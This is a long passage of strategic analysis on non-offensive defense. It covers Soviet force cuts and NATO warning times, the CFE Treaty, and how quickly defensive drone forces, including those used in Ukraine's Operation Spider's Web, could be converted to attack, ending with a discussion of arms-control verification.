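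Moscow carried out the program unevenly. The National Intelligence Council's *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals* (1989) reported that about half the promised tanks had left Eastern Europe by September 1989, along with two assault-crossing units. But the Soviet army had apparently given some of the crossing units' equipment to forces staying in East Germany. It had added artillery to its remaining divisions, and it was keeping many tanks that Soviet officials had said it would destroy. It had also moved half its light bombers from the forward area to the western Soviet Union, from which they could quickly return.

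The analysts nevertheless judged the withdrawal to be real. They expected it to produce a smaller army "optimized for defense" that could still carry out limited attacks. A deep offensive would first require a long and massive mobilization.

### What happened to warning times

American intelligence analysts estimated how long the Warsaw Pact would need to prepare an invasion, which indicated how much warning NATO could expect. They used "front" to mean a Soviet group of armies. The table compares preparation times before and after the unilateral cuts, using figures from the National Intelligence Council assessment.

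| Type of attack | Fully prepared, before cuts | Fully prepared, after cuts | Without final training, before cuts | Without final training, after cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three fronts in the first wave | 14–21 days | 35–45 days | 7–14 days | 9–16 days |
| Four fronts in the first wave | 28–35 days | 40–50 days | 14–21 days | 18–25 days |

After the cuts, Soviet commanders preparing a three-front attack would have had to bring more divisions from the western Soviet Union, fill them with reservists and train them, which added at least three weeks. The analysts also thought that the loss of tanks virtually eliminated the chance of a successful attack with only 24 to 48 hours' warning, the kind of attack that gives a defender the most reason to shoot first.

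The cuts made much less difference if Moscow was willing to attack with poorly trained reservists, because preparation would then take only two to four days longer than before. The analysts expected Soviet planners to consider such an attack very risky, so NATO's added security depended partly on Soviet caution.

American estimates of how long an attack would take to prepare rose partly for reasons unrelated to restructuring. In 1984 analysts thought a three-front attack would take only 10 to 12 days to prepare. By 1989 they had raised the estimate to 14 to 21 days, even without the cuts, because they had reassessed the readiness of Soviet divisions and NATO's forces had improved.

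The cuts also affected the Warsaw Pact's incentive to strike first. In a February 1989 estimate, the Director of Central Intelligence wrote that Soviet leaders might attack before their forces had fully mobilized if they believed they had a temporary lead in preparations, or if they feared that NATO's buildup was turning the balance against them. The estimate concluded that the cuts would greatly reduce the Pact's ability to attack after partial mobilization, making such an attack less likely. This is close to what advocates of non-offensive defense had predicted.

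But a smaller forward army would also have needed more reinforcements in a crisis. Moving two fronts' worth of tanks toward Germany would have alarmed NATO, even if Moscow only wanted to defend its allies. The longer warning times also depended on NATO keeping its forces at their existing strength. If NATO had made unilateral cuts in response, the Warsaw Pact would have needed fewer troops to attack and less time to prepare. This is a problem for advocates of step-by-step reductions, because NATO's reciprocal cuts could have undone some of the benefit unless they were in forces meant for attack.

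### Force structure or politics?

The analysts made their estimate of 40 to 50 days in September 1989, before the Berlin Wall fell, and assumed that Eastern Europe's governments would stay as they were. The added weeks therefore came from changes in the armies rather than in politics.

By April 1990 the National Intelligence Council thought political events had had an even greater effect. East European armies had made up nearly half of the Warsaw Pact's first wave in Central Europe, and Moscow could no longer count on them to fight. Nor could it be sure of moving its own reinforcements through Poland or Czechoslovakia. The Soviet Union had also agreed to withdraw all its troops from Czechoslovakia and Hungary by mid-1991, which raised the number of departing divisions from six to at least 11. The Council concluded that the Warsaw Pact was no longer a significant offensive threat.

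These estimates measured what Soviet forces could do, not how afraid people were. Fear was falling for political reasons before the Soviet army had finished changing. In September 1989 American analysts reported that West European leaders and voters already saw less of a military threat, although about half of the promised tank withdrawals had not yet happened. By then Moscow and Washington had agreed to scrap their intermediate-range missiles, and Soviet troops had left Afghanistan.

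American officials were slower to relax. According to the National Security Archive (2018), declassified documents show how much the UN speech surprised them and how reluctant the incoming Bush administration was to compromise with Gorbachev. Knight quotes a CIA assessment, written six days before the speech, in which the agency expected bold and possibly unilateral Soviet moves and called them a "greater challenge" for the West. The director of the Defense Intelligence Agency dissented from the February 1989 estimate because he considered the continuity in Soviet military policy as important as the changes.

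The suspicion had some basis. Gorbachev did want West Europeans to spend less on defense, and a smaller Soviet threat was the obvious way to persuade them. A government that distrusts its rival can treat even a real withdrawal as a ploy. Western governments were also poorly prepared to respond. In February 1988, ten months before the UN speech, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) complained in its newsletter that the West did not know what kind of agreement it wanted in Europe.

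Later scholars disagree about what persuaded the West. The political scientist Andrew Kydd explains the end of the Cold War through costly signals, which are concessions that an expansionist government would be unlikely to make. The 1988 cuts fit this explanation well. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth put more weight on Soviet economic decline, which made the old military policy too expensive to continue. These explanations can both be right, since decline may have led Moscow to make the concessions that persuaded Western governments to trust it.

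The military and political changes also affected each other. In the speech that announced the cuts, Gorbachev said that every nation should be free to choose its own system. Withdrawing tank divisions made this more believable in Warsaw and Budapest, and the revolutions of 1989 then reduced the threat to NATO more than the cuts did. The restructuring clearly changed military estimates, and it probably helped the political thaw. But it took place under a leader who was already seeking better relations, so it is poor evidence that a defensive posture could reassure a rival while relations were getting worse.

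### The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe

Twenty-two countries signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in Paris on 19 November 1990. The preamble to the *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* gives high priority to eliminating the ability to launch a surprise attack or begin a large-scale offensive in Europe. The negotiators had thus adopted much of the purpose of non-offensive defense, though they pursued it through the equal ceilings that its advocates distrusted. According to NTI, an American nonproliferation organization, each alliance could have no more than:

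- 20,000 tanks
- 30,000 armored combat vehicles
- 20,000 artillery pieces
- 6,800 combat aircraft
- 2,000 attack helicopters

The treaty also contained rules that made equal numbers safer. Each alliance could keep only 16,500 tanks and 740 armored bridge-laying vehicles in active units, and its remaining tanks had to stay in designated storage sites. *The CFE Treaty Is Dead* (Simonet, 2025) describes separate ceilings for four zones between the Atlantic and the Urals, which limited how many weapons an alliance could mass in the center. The treaty did not limit mines, fortifications or portable antitank missiles, so a government could strengthen its defenses while giving up tanks.

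Von Hippel puts the further reduction at 13,000 tanks for the Warsaw Pact and 4,000 for NATO. Before the signing, the National Intelligence Council had judged that cuts on the proposed scale would leave the Pact unable to carry out its traditional offensive, even if it mobilized all its forces west of the Urals. The Pact could still have kept its smaller forces at higher readiness and attacked for limited aims, giving NATO little more warning than before. American analysts did not expect Moscow to find such an attack attractive, because it risked nuclear war for a small gain.

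The inspections were unusually intrusive. Every year each government told the others where its units were and how many treaty-limited weapons they had. Foreign inspectors could arrive at a declared site on short notice and count the equipment. A government had to accept a quota of these visits, though it could refuse a "challenge" inspection of other places. Inspectors also watched the destruction of surplus weapons, and by the end of 1995 the parties had destroyed or converted more than 50,000. Counting worked because tanks are large and hard to disguise, and a country cannot build thousands of them quickly.

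The treaty did not apply east of the Urals, and the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons there before the signing to keep them out of the count. Western governments protested, and Moscow later promised to destroy some of them. Weapons in Siberia were still much less threatening than weapons in Saxony, because bringing them back would have required a long and visible movement by rail.

The treaty itself probably did little to end the fear of war. According to the encyclopedia entry *CFE Treaty*, it mainly reduced Soviet forces and hardly affected NATO's, an outcome that would have been inconceivable if the Cold War had not been nearly over. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the Warsaw Pact had disintegrated by the time governments ratified the treaty in 1992. The negotiators had worked out a balance between two alliances, but only one still existed. The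 treaty was more useful for making the reductions last and giving governments regular proof that their neighbors were complying.

The parties signed an adapted version with national ceilings in 1999, but NATO members refused to ratify it until Russia withdrew its remaining troops from Georgia and Moldova. Russia complained that former Warsaw Pact members were joining NATO while the old limits still restricted Russian deployments. It stopped carrying out the treaty in December 2007. The United States and its allies stopped sharing treaty data with Russia in 2011, and Russia left the treaty's consultative group in 2015. Russia formally withdrew from the treaty on 7 November 2023, and NATO members suspended their own participation in response.

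By then Russia had invaded Georgia and Ukraine, which took only a fraction of the tanks the treaty had once allowed the Warsaw Pact. Limits designed to balance two alliances gave little protection to a smaller country outside both. The treaty's collapse also shows how much the inspections depended on political relations, because governments lost this source of information as distrust grew and they needed it most.

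### Smaller cases

Austria, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland relied heavily on reservists and territorial defense during the Cold War. Their neighbors had little reason to fear an invasion by them, but this proves little about the effect of defensive postures because the countries were also small and neutral. Moscow worried that a stronger power might attack the Soviet Union through Finland. A 1948 treaty committed Finland to resist such an attack, and an army able to defend Finnish territory made that promise more believable. Defensive strength may therefore reassure a large neighbor that the defender could never threaten alone.

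South Africa adopted the language of non-offensive defense after apartheid. Its armed forces had repeatedly attacked neighboring countries in the 1970s and 1980s, and its 1996 defense white paper called for a "primarily defensive orientation and posture." The neighbors had much less to fear by then, but the new government's friendly relations with the region explain this better than the white paper does. The new posture did not end operations abroad. In September 1998, South African troops entered Lesotho to put down a mutiny after Lesotho's prime minister asked for help.

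Yugoslavia came closer to the dispersed defense that Horst Afheldt had in mind. After the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, Yugoslavia set up territorial forces in each republic, with local commanders and scattered weapons depots, to support the federal army. The Soviet Union never invaded Yugoslavia, though there is no way to know whether the territorial forces were the reason.

When the federation broke apart, the same arrangement helped its people fight one another. The federal army tried to take control of the territorial forces' weapons in 1990, but Slovenia kept enough of them to resist the army the following year. In Croatia and Bosnia, weapons and trained men from the territorial forces ended up on opposing sides. Ethnic and political conflict caused the wars, but the dispersed weapons made it easier to start fighting. An army that doesn't threaten foreign countries can still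 be dangerous to its own citizens, particularly where local authorities control the weapons depots and may want to secede.

### Does an advantage for attack lead to more war?

A handful of cases cannot show whether wars are generally more common when attack has the advantage. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera tried to answer this in a 1998 article, *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, by examining Europe since 1789, the United States since 1789, and ancient China. For each period he judged how easy conquest was and how easy leaders believed it to be, taking into account military technology, doctrine, geography, social conditions and diplomacy. He found more war when conquest was easy or leaders thought it was. He also concluded that, in modern times, leaders had believed attack had the advantage much more often than it actually did.

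Critics objected that Van Evera's measure was too broad. If a weak alliance counts as an advantage for attack, the theory can explain wars that have little to do with weapons or military posture. His ratings also depended on his own judgment, and he made them knowing which periods had been violent.

The small number of periods makes this a serious problem. Suppose a historian divides the past into six periods and rates three of them as favorable to attack. The probability that those three would also be the most violent by chance is 1 in 20. A match would be fairly good evidence if the historian had made the ratings without knowing when the wars happened, but much weaker evidence if knowledge of the wars influenced even one or two ratings.

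Later studies used larger datasets. Karen Ruth Adams's *Attack and Conquer?* (2003) divided 1800 to 1997 into periods when technology favored attack, defense or nuclear deterrence, and found that attacks and conquests involving great powers were more common in periods that favored attack. *Offense-Defense Theory* (2005), by Yoav Gortzak, Yoram Haftel and Kevin Sweeney, tested the theory on wars and lesser military disputes and found little support for it. The contrast suggests that the result depends on how researchers measure the balance between attack and defense and which conflicts they count.

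Even a firm statistical link would be only indirect evidence for non-offensive defense. These studies mostly compare whole periods, in which every country has access to much the same technology, but a government considering a defensive posture needs to know how its own rival will react. A better test would follow pairs of rivals over time and check whether one side's war plans and threat assessments changed in the years after the other gave up bridging units, long-range aircraft or forward bases. The Soviet records from 1988 to 1991 would cover one such pair, but researchers would need many more, including some in which political relations did not improve at the same time.

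## How quickly could defensive autonomous systems be turned to attack?

Gorbachev's withdrawals gave NATO weeks of extra warning because Soviet commanders would have had to bring back tanks and divisions before a large attack. A defense that relies on drones and software might not provide the same warning. How quickly a government could convert such a defense depends on the kind of attack.

A disarming strike is meant to destroy so much of a rival's forces in the first hours that the rival can neither defend itself nor retaliate. A campaign of raids damages targets such as refineries and power stations over months, without taking territory. An invasion takes territory and holds it.

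Suppose a country has short-range attack drones, interceptors and sensors on its own side of the border. The table shows what it would still need in order to attack a neighbor.

| Requirement | What the force has at home | Attacks that need more | What closes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Tens of kilometers | All, except strikes just across the border | New drones, or carriers that bring the old ones closer |
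| Payload | Enough to destroy a vehicle | Raids on large buildings, invasion | New production |
| Navigation abroad | Maps and images of its own territory | All | Mostly software |
| Target data | Sensors that watch the border | All, especially a disarming strike | Satellites, agents and reconnaissance, with software to sort the results |
| Launch points near the enemy | Positions at home | Disarming strike, invasion | Movement, open or covert |
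| Supply | Local depots and cables | Invasion, long campaigns of raids | Trucks, stocks and factories |
| Protection on the move | Hidden positions and local air defense | Invasion | Mobile air defense and armor |
| Troops to occupy | Reservists who fight near home | Invasion | Mobilization |

### What a software update can do

A software update could remove the digital boundary that keeps drones inside their own country, load maps and images of the neighbor's territory, and change the planning system's target priorities. If engineers had tested the update in advance, an army could probably install it on thousands of drones within hours or days. The update could not show where the neighbor had hidden its forces that morning, although AI could search new satellite images for them much faster than people can.

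Such an update is most dangerous close to the border. A crew that launches from the border with 20 kilometers of cable can already reach a garrison 10 kilometers inside the neighboring country, without any change to the drone. A government could show restraint by keeping its launchers farther from the border than the drones can fly, so that it would have to move them forward before attacking. But this would leave its own border towns without cover, and the distance required keeps growing with the drones' range. Kostiuk and colleagues give the usual range of Russian fiber-optic drones as 10 to 25 kilometers, but mention reports of 50 and even 65.

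Supporting the drones becomes harder farther from the border. In *Interceptor Training and Employment*, the American soldiers Bower and Martire (2026) described a course they took on the P1-Sun, a Ukrainian drone that destroys other drones in flight. They stressed that the aircraft is only one part of a system that includes a ground station, directional antennas, a stock of charged batteries, a pilot and a navigator, and a wider network to detect targets. Only six to eight aircraft could operate in one area before the radio channels became too crowded. An army that took its interceptors abroad would have to bring the rest of the system too, and do without most of its home sensors.

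The crews would be easier to convert than the equipment. Nearly half the class failed the flying test at the start of the course. Bower and Martire consider interception much more complex than piloting a one-way attack drone, so interceptor pilots could probably learn attack missions quickly. AI might eventually do most of the flying, which would remove the shortage of pilots for both defense and attack. But in April 2026 the two soldiers still thought fully automatic interception was too expensive and unrealistic in the field.

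### Operation Spider's Web

Limited range is the main physical safeguard against using a force of small drones to attack, but Ukraine got around it on 1 June 2025. In Operation Spider's Web (unrelated to the German spider-and-web model), Ukraine's security service used short-range drones to attack four Russian air bases. The nearest was about 470 kilometers from the Ukrainian border, and the farthest, Belaya in Siberia, was more than 4,000 kilometers away.

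The drones took off from trucks parked near the bases instead of flying from Ukraine. According to *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, an analysis from CSIS, a Washington research institute, Ukrainian agents smuggled about 150 drones into Russia and hid them on cargo trucks. Russian drivers who did not know what they were carrying parked the trucks, and the Ukrainians launched 117 drones. Planning had begun more than 18 months earlier. The Security Service of Ukraine had also set up a front company in Russia with offices, warehouses and hired drivers, as its head explained in the service's *'Spider Web' is the result of a unique symbiosis*.

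The Security Service of Ukraine claimed in *SSU releases unique footage of special operation 'Spider Web'* that it had hit 41 aircraft. Most independent estimates are much lower. Liang (2025) concluded in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* that the attack probably destroyed 11 bombers and a cargo plane, all at two of the four bases. American officials believed that the drones had hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025).

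Analysts using satellite images and video counted 12 to 23 aircraft damaged or destroyed, according to The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb*. The higher counts depend on drone footage of strikes that left no visible damage in satellite images. Some of those drones may have failed to explode, or the images may have been too coarse to show the damage. If the attack destroyed 12 aircraft, Ukraine used about ten drones per aircraft.

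Ukrainian sources claimed that the attack had hit 34% of Russia's cruise-missile carriers. OSW (2025), a Polish research center, could confirm 12 bombers destroyed or damaged, which it estimated at nearly 10% of the strike potential of Russia's long-range aviation. Both percentages imply a fleet of roughly 120 aircraft, so the sources disagree mainly about how many aircraft the drones hit.

Even the lower figure is a serious loss. Russia builds about one strategic bomber a year and would need at least seven years to replace those it lost, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). But the operation did not come close to disarming Russia. The German general who coordinates his country's military aid to Ukraine said Russia still had 90% of its strategic bombers, StratNews Global reported. He expected no immediate drop in Russian strikes on Ukraine. Russia also kept its land-based and submarine-launched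 nuclear missiles.

AI played a supporting role. Human operators flew the drones remotely through Russian mobile phone networks. The Security Service of Ukraine reported that some drones used AI to follow a planned route after they lost the signal. CSIS thinks image recognition probably helped the operators aim, but found no public confirmation that any drone carried out an autonomous strike. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organization, says AI of this kind often consists of simple algorithms trained on narrow sets of images, which in this case reportedly included pictures of Russian aircraft models in Ukrainian museums. The operation relied on trucks and agents to cover the 4,000 kilometers, which a software update could not have done.

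The operation is strong evidence that a drone can threaten targets farther from its owner's territory than its range suggests. Range is measured from the launch point, and a small drone is easy to carry closer to its target. A neighboring state that sees only short-range drones in an arsenal therefore can't conclude that its distant air bases are safe.

The limit did delay the attack for a long time, though, and kept it small. The service had bought five trucks for 150 drones, about 30 per truck. At that rate, an attack with 10,000 drones would need more than 300 trucks, and every additional driver, warehouse and border crossing would raise the risk of discovery. CEPA, an American policy institute, judged a year later that Ukraine could not easily repeat the operation at the same scale and that Russia was better prepared, though smaller attacks remained possible.

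A short range therefore gives some protection against a strike that a government decides on during a crisis, but much less if the government hid drones near the rival's bases months earlier. The preparation is then already over when the crisis begins, and the final order may come without warning. Better AI would make hidden drones more dangerous. The Russians could have stopped remotely piloted drones by cutting mobile service around their bases, but that would not stop a drone that can find its target on its own.

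Armies can also extend the range of small drones openly. In late September 2025, Ukrainian and Russian sources reported that Russian forces were using cheap fixed-wing drones to carry smaller ones more than 25 kilometers, according to the Institute for the Study of War. Using carrier drones doesn't require agents in enemy territory or 18 months of planning. A government that wants its range limits to reassure a neighbor would have to give up carrier drones as well as long-range drones.

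The no-target principle rules out targets like the bombers at Belaya, because they were few, expensive and parked in the open. The same number of drones would have done far less damage to infantry teams hidden in thousands of places.

### A campaign of raids

A campaign of raids needs less secrecy than a disarming strike, because the attacker returns night after night and does not have to destroy everything at once, but it needs far more weapons. Russia attacked Ukrainian cities and infrastructure with 5,744 long-range drones in June 2026, or more than 190 a day, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation. This was the lowest monthly figure since February.

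Ukraine's own campaign grew quickly after Spider's Web. By one estimate cited by CEPA, Ukraine fired more than 2,000 missiles and drones at Russia in April 2026, a record at the time. In June, Russia's Defense Ministry said it had intercepted 660 drones in a single attack (Michigan Public, 2026). Western officials and analysts told reporters that the campaign had choked Russian fuel supplies and military deliveries and stalled operations at the front.

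Hardly any of a defender's front-line drones could take part in a campaign of long-range strikes. Ukraine's target of 7 million drones for 2026 averages more than 580,000 a month, and the 2,000 missiles and drones it fired at Russia in April equal about 0.3% of that monthly number. Most of the 7 million are small drones that can't reach a distant refinery or carry enough explosive to do much damage there. A software update can't increase their range or payload, so the defender would need a steady supply of different aircraft with larger engines and fuel tanks.

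Ukraine's experience gives a rough idea of how long it takes to build up a long-range drone campaign. Ukraine struck targets in Russia fairly rarely until early 2024 and took about two years to reach thousands of launches a month, with a wartime economy and foreign money. A richer country at peace could be faster if its factories already made similar aircraft for civilian use. AI could shorten the design work and help run the production lines. But the country would still need a supply of engines and explosives, and it would have trouble presenting several thousand new long-range drones a month as border defenses.

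Intermediate-range drones are more ambiguous. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, explains that their spread would force Russia to guard highways dozens of kilometers behind the front with constant surveillance and mobile anti-drone teams. A defender can use such drones to cut an invader's supplies on occupied ground, but they could fly as far into a neighboring country with only a change of orders. A defense-only army that buys them can defend itself better but reassures its neighbors less.

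### An invasion that holds ground

A defensive drone force is less suited to invasion than to any other kind of attack. Troops have to enter towns, control roads and stay there, supplied with food, fuel and ammunition. Drones can destroy defenders ahead of the troops, but they cannot search a town's cellars or govern it.

Drones also make it harder for either side to move. In August 2026, while both countries were launching huge long-range attacks, PBS reported that large numbers of drones and ground robots were restricting troop movements along a front of about 1,250 kilometers. Analysts judged that neither side was making significant progress. This is only indirect evidence about converting defensive systems to attack, because neither army consisted mainly of defensive drones. But both had far more drones than any peacetime force, and neither could use them to make a large advance possible.

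Like the mobile units of the spider-and-web model, a converted drone force would lose much of its support once it left its own territory. Its crews would need vehicles, which would be exposed to the neighbor's drones.

Ground robots might eventually take over some of the work, but so far they help mostly with supply and evacuation. Kostiuk and colleagues found that Ukrainian units typically had two or three robots for every 30 soldiers, and that most robots needed a human operator within line of sight. The last stretch to the front was the hardest because enemy drones could see the robots. Robots have become much more common since then, but they still support infantry rather than replace it. A government would still have to call up and transport tens of thousands of soldiers to occupy a neighbor of any size.

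A country that already has a conventional army is an important exception, because it can use its drones to support an invasion by that army. It could also seize a small area near the border with light troops, covered by drones launched from its own side. Short-range drones need little conversion for that, and the troops might need only a few days to assemble.

### Naval drones and interceptors

Ukraine's naval drones show how far a defensive role can widen. In 2022 Ukraine had almost no navy, and Russian warships were blocking its ports. According to Kostiuk and colleagues, its first naval drones were used in one-off attacks on single Russian ships. By 2024–25 commanders could control several groups of drones at once, each with a different function. The drones were by then also attacking ports, air defenses, oil tankers, and the helicopters and fighters Russia sent against them. Together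 with missiles and aerial drones, they helped Ukraine reopen its export routes and push the Russian fleet away from its coast.

Ukraine made this change partly out of necessity. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports that the success rate of sea-drone attacks fell from 85% to under 10% as the Russians adapted. Ships hiding in port were hard to ram, so Ukraine turned some of its boats into carriers for small aerial drones. Boats meant to keep warships away from the coast then launched drones that hit Russian air defenses on land.

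Other changes extended the boats' range or gave them new weapons. In October 2025 Ukraine unveiled a Sea Baby naval drone that could travel 1,500 kilometers, up from 1,000, and carry up to 2,000 kilograms, according to *Ukraine unveils upgraded 'Sea Baby' drone* (Blackburn, 2025). The Independent reported that it also had AI to help tell friend from foe, and that some versions carried rocket launchers or machine guns. In May 2025 a different model, the Magura V7, used modified air-to-air missiles to shoot down a Russian Su-30 fighter, a first for an uncrewed boat, according to Kasapoglu.

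Uncrewed boats have also taken on defensive roles. Trevithick (2026) reports in *Ukraine's Newest USV Is A Super Sized Mothership Packed With Anti-Drone Interceptors* that the Magura MV11 can stay at sea for days, carries interceptors and can serve as a floating counter-drone battery. Defense Express' *Ukraine's Intelligence Reveals Katran Maritime Platforms Used in Unusual Air Defense Operation* describes another type of boat working with radar, interceptor drones and F-16 fighters.

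These new roles took more than new software. Engineers upgraded the MV11's interceptors and communications specifically for use at sea, according to Militarnyi's *Sting Interceptor Drones Integrated With MAGURA MV11 Naval Drone* (2026). The development from ramming ships to launching aircraft took about three years. But once a navy has a boat that can carry several kinds of load, it may be able to change the boat's role by changing the load. The vessel described in Struck-Feshchenko's *Ukraine's National Guard Reveals New Drone Boat for FPV Strikes* (2026) can both launch small attack drones and intercept aerial threats, so it needs no conversion.

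For a country that wants a defense-only navy, the size and range of its boats may therefore matter more than the weapons they carry on a given day. A boat that can cross the Black Sea and carry two tons can be used for attack as well as defense, while one that has to return to shore within a few hours is much closer to the mines and coastal missiles that advocates of non-offensive defense favored.

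Interceptor drones have changed less. Levytska (2026) reported in *Ukraine launches P1-Sun and Sting interceptor drones from aircraft* that in April 2026 Ukraine was launching P1-Sun interceptors from aircraft instead of from the ground. This extended their reach, but their targets were still Russian attack drones. Trainees on the course that Bower and Martire attended flew loops of about 10 kilometers and usually stayed in the air for 10 to 15 minutes. These training flights were not the limit of the aircraft, but an interceptor made for short, fast missions is poorly suited to a distant raid.

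However, the airframes are not inherently defensive. Militarnyi's *Rebels Gain Access to Secret Russian UBB-M Interceptor Project* (2026) reports that, according to hacked documents, a Russian company has considered adapting one of its attack drones into an interceptor. If that is possible, engineers may also be able to adapt some interceptors to hit ground targets.

A more serious concern is that interceptors could accompany an attacking force and still do the same task. Interceptors on trucks, boats or aircraft could supply the mobile air defense that an army following Møller's "missing link" design might have given up. Fixed launch sites would be more reassuring, but they are easier for an enemy to find and destroy.

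### How much of its defense would a rival have to convert?

The earlier example of two countries that specialized in defense gives a rough idea of how hard conversion would be. Each has a defense of 120 and an attack of 80. Suppose that one of them, the rival, plans to invade the other, the neighbor, and that a surprise strike would destroy 10% of the neighbor's defense. The neighbor would keep 108, so the rival's converted units would have to add more than 28 to its attack.

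A unit that moves from defense to attack will usually lose some of its value, because it leaves its depots, sensors and familiar ground behind. If *e* is the share of its value that it keeps, the amount of defense the rival has to convert is

28 / *e*

At half efficiency (*e* = 0.5), this comes to 56, or about 47% of the rival's defense. The rival then has 64 left to defend against the neighbor's attack of 80. The table shows the result for other efficiencies. All these figures are invented, and nobody has measured the efficiency of a real conversion.

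| Value kept after conversion | Defense converted | Share of the rival's defense | Defense left against an attack of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 28 | 23% | 92 |
| 70% | 40 | 33% | 80 |
| 50% | 56 | 47% | 64 |
| 25% | 112 | 93% | 8 |

Above 70%, the rival can prepare an invasion without leaving itself open to attack at home, which it cannot do below that level.

The neighbor's warning time depends on how fast the rival converts its defenses. Suppose the rival can convert 4 units of defense a week, at half efficiency. It will need 14 weeks to convert 56 units. After ten weeks its defense falls to 80, no more than the neighbor's attack, but its attack has reached only 100, still too weak to win. The rival is therefore exposed for the last four weeks and cannot yet invade successfully. If the neighbor notices the conversion after two weeks, it has 12 weeks to respond.

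The neighbor can keep his margin without matching the whole conversion. The rival's attack grows by 2 a week, and the neighbor expects to lose a tenth of his defense to surprise, so he needs to add a little over 2 a week to it. Mines, decoys and short-range drones are among the quickest defenses to add. Adding them would not alarm the rival further, as building up his own attack might.

The rival's exposure deters conversion only if the neighbor can attack. A neighbor with no offensive forces could not exploit the rival's weakness, so the rival could convert nearly all its defenses without risk unless it had other enemies. The purest form of non-offensive defense therefore gives a rival the least reason to keep its own defenses up.

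Exposure can also make a crisis worse. In the last four weeks, the neighbor would know that the rival was preparing to invade and that the rival's defense was temporarily too weak. The neighbor would have good reason to strike first, and the rival, fearing that, might attack before it was ready. A slow conversion gives diplomats time to act, but it also prolongs this dangerous period.

Better AI could change several of these figures. Software that helped converted units find their way and recognize targets on unfamiliar ground would raise *e*. At full efficiency and the same pace, the rival would need seven weeks instead of 14 and would never be exposed. If conversion consisted mostly of software changes, it might take days. Such speed is plausible for strikes near the border, but an invasion would still have to wait for trucks and troops.

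AI could have a larger effect by making the opening strike more destructive. If surprise destroyed 20% of the neighbor's defense instead of 10%, the neighbor would keep 96 units, and the rival would need to add only 16 to its attack. At 50% efficiency, the rival would convert 32 units, or 27% of its defense, and keep 88 for defense. In this example, doubling the surprise loss helps the rival more than raising conversion efficiency from 50% to 70%. Spider's Web damaged or destroyed roughly a tenth of Russia's bombers, but those targets were concentrated, and the attack took 18 months to prepare. Destroying a fifth of a dispersed defense would require a much larger operation.

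The defender can use AI too. If better decoys, dispersal and interceptors reduced its losses in a surprise attack to 5%, it would keep 114 units. The rival would then have to convert 68 units, or 57% of its defense, leaving only 52. At 4 units a week, the conversion would take 17 weeks.

The example applies only to invasion, because it assumes the rival's attack has to overcome the neighbor's whole defense. A campaign of raids only has to get some weapons through. A government could reassign 5% of its factories and crews to long-range drones and do lasting damage to a neighbor's refineries, while keeping its own defense almost as strong.

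## Could a rival check that the restraint is real?

A neighbor can respond to a conversion only if it notices one. Inspectors under the 1990 treaty could detect a conversion by counting tanks, but software is harder to check because an army can copy a program onto 10,000 drones at almost no cost, replace it overnight, and restore the old version before the inspectors return.

Inspectors could ask to read a drone's code. But code that shows how the drone recognizes a tank may also show how to disguise one, and a reader who finds a flaw in the radio link could take over the drone. An honest government therefore has good reason to refuse an inspection that might clear it, and its rival cannot tell that refusal from a dishonest government's.

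### Detection and disclosure

Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception*, a 2023 study of 24 weapon technologies, explain why governments have managed to limit some weapons and not others. An agreement has to give each side enough information to detect cheating without revealing so much that it exposes military or commercial secrets. They argue that two properties of a technology determine how hard this is:

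- **Distinguishability** is how easily an outsider can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on the technology's physical features, how its owner develops and deploys it, and how fast the civilian version can become a weapon. When distinguishability is low, an agreement needs more monitoring.
- **Integration** is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When integration is high, inspectors are likely to see things that have nothing to do with the agreement.

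The table gives examples of the four combinations.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions look different** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with few obstacles | Tanks, artillery and aircraft: agreements with limited inspections or none |
| **Military and civilian versions look alike** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones since 2006, cyber weapons and satellites since 1970: no agreements |

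Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination the "dead zone." Its one agreement, on biological weapons, has no system of verification.

A technology can move from one cell to another. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles, but Soviet space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites as the missiles. Washington wanted inspectors at both missile and space launch sites, Moscow refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets still took off from large, well-known launch centers. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits. This is encouraging for non-offensive defense because it suggests that a government can make its restraint easier to check by changing how it deploys a weapon.

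A ban on anti-satellite weapons, by contrast, would have been hard to verify. When the superpowers discussed one in 1978, the Soviets wanted it to cover the American Space Shuttle, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that the inspections needed to settle such doubts could disclose too much.

Vaynman and Volpe replaced Jervis's distinction between offensive and defensive forces with one between military and civilian uses. An interceptor drone may be as obviously military as a tank and still leave doubt about whether it is meant for attack or defense. Their theory therefore suggests that governments will find it hard to limit the number of drones, but it does not show that a neighbor cannot tell a defensive drone force from an offensive one.

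The same four questions about appearance, development, deployment and conversion can help with that problem, though Vaynman and Volpe did not test them for it. A drone that trails a cable and is kept at a depot well inside the country does fairly well on them, while a long-range drone does badly because only orders keep it from crossing the border.

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the dead zone and think attempts to control it will face "insurmountable" problems. That is a strong prediction to base on five technologies, especially since they classified the technologies using their own judgment. They advise regulating what states do with AI instead of what AI they possess, but admit that a government would then discover a violation only after the damage has occurred.

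### What a neighbor can still see

Large attacks need heavy equipment, supplies and people, which software does not replace. The table gives rough judgments about seven signs a neighbor could watch for. The warning times assume the neighbor is already watching for them.

| Sign | How well it indicates an attack | Likely warning |
|---|---|---|
| Factories | Well for raids, if they make long-range drones with large warheads | Months to years |
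| Launch vehicles | Well for carrier drones, poorly for ordinary trucks | Days to weeks, or none if civilian trucks hide the drones |
| Stockpiles | Moderately, since a long defense also needs large stocks | Weeks to months |
| Fuel and bridging equipment near the border | Very well, especially if the equipment is mobile | Days to weeks |
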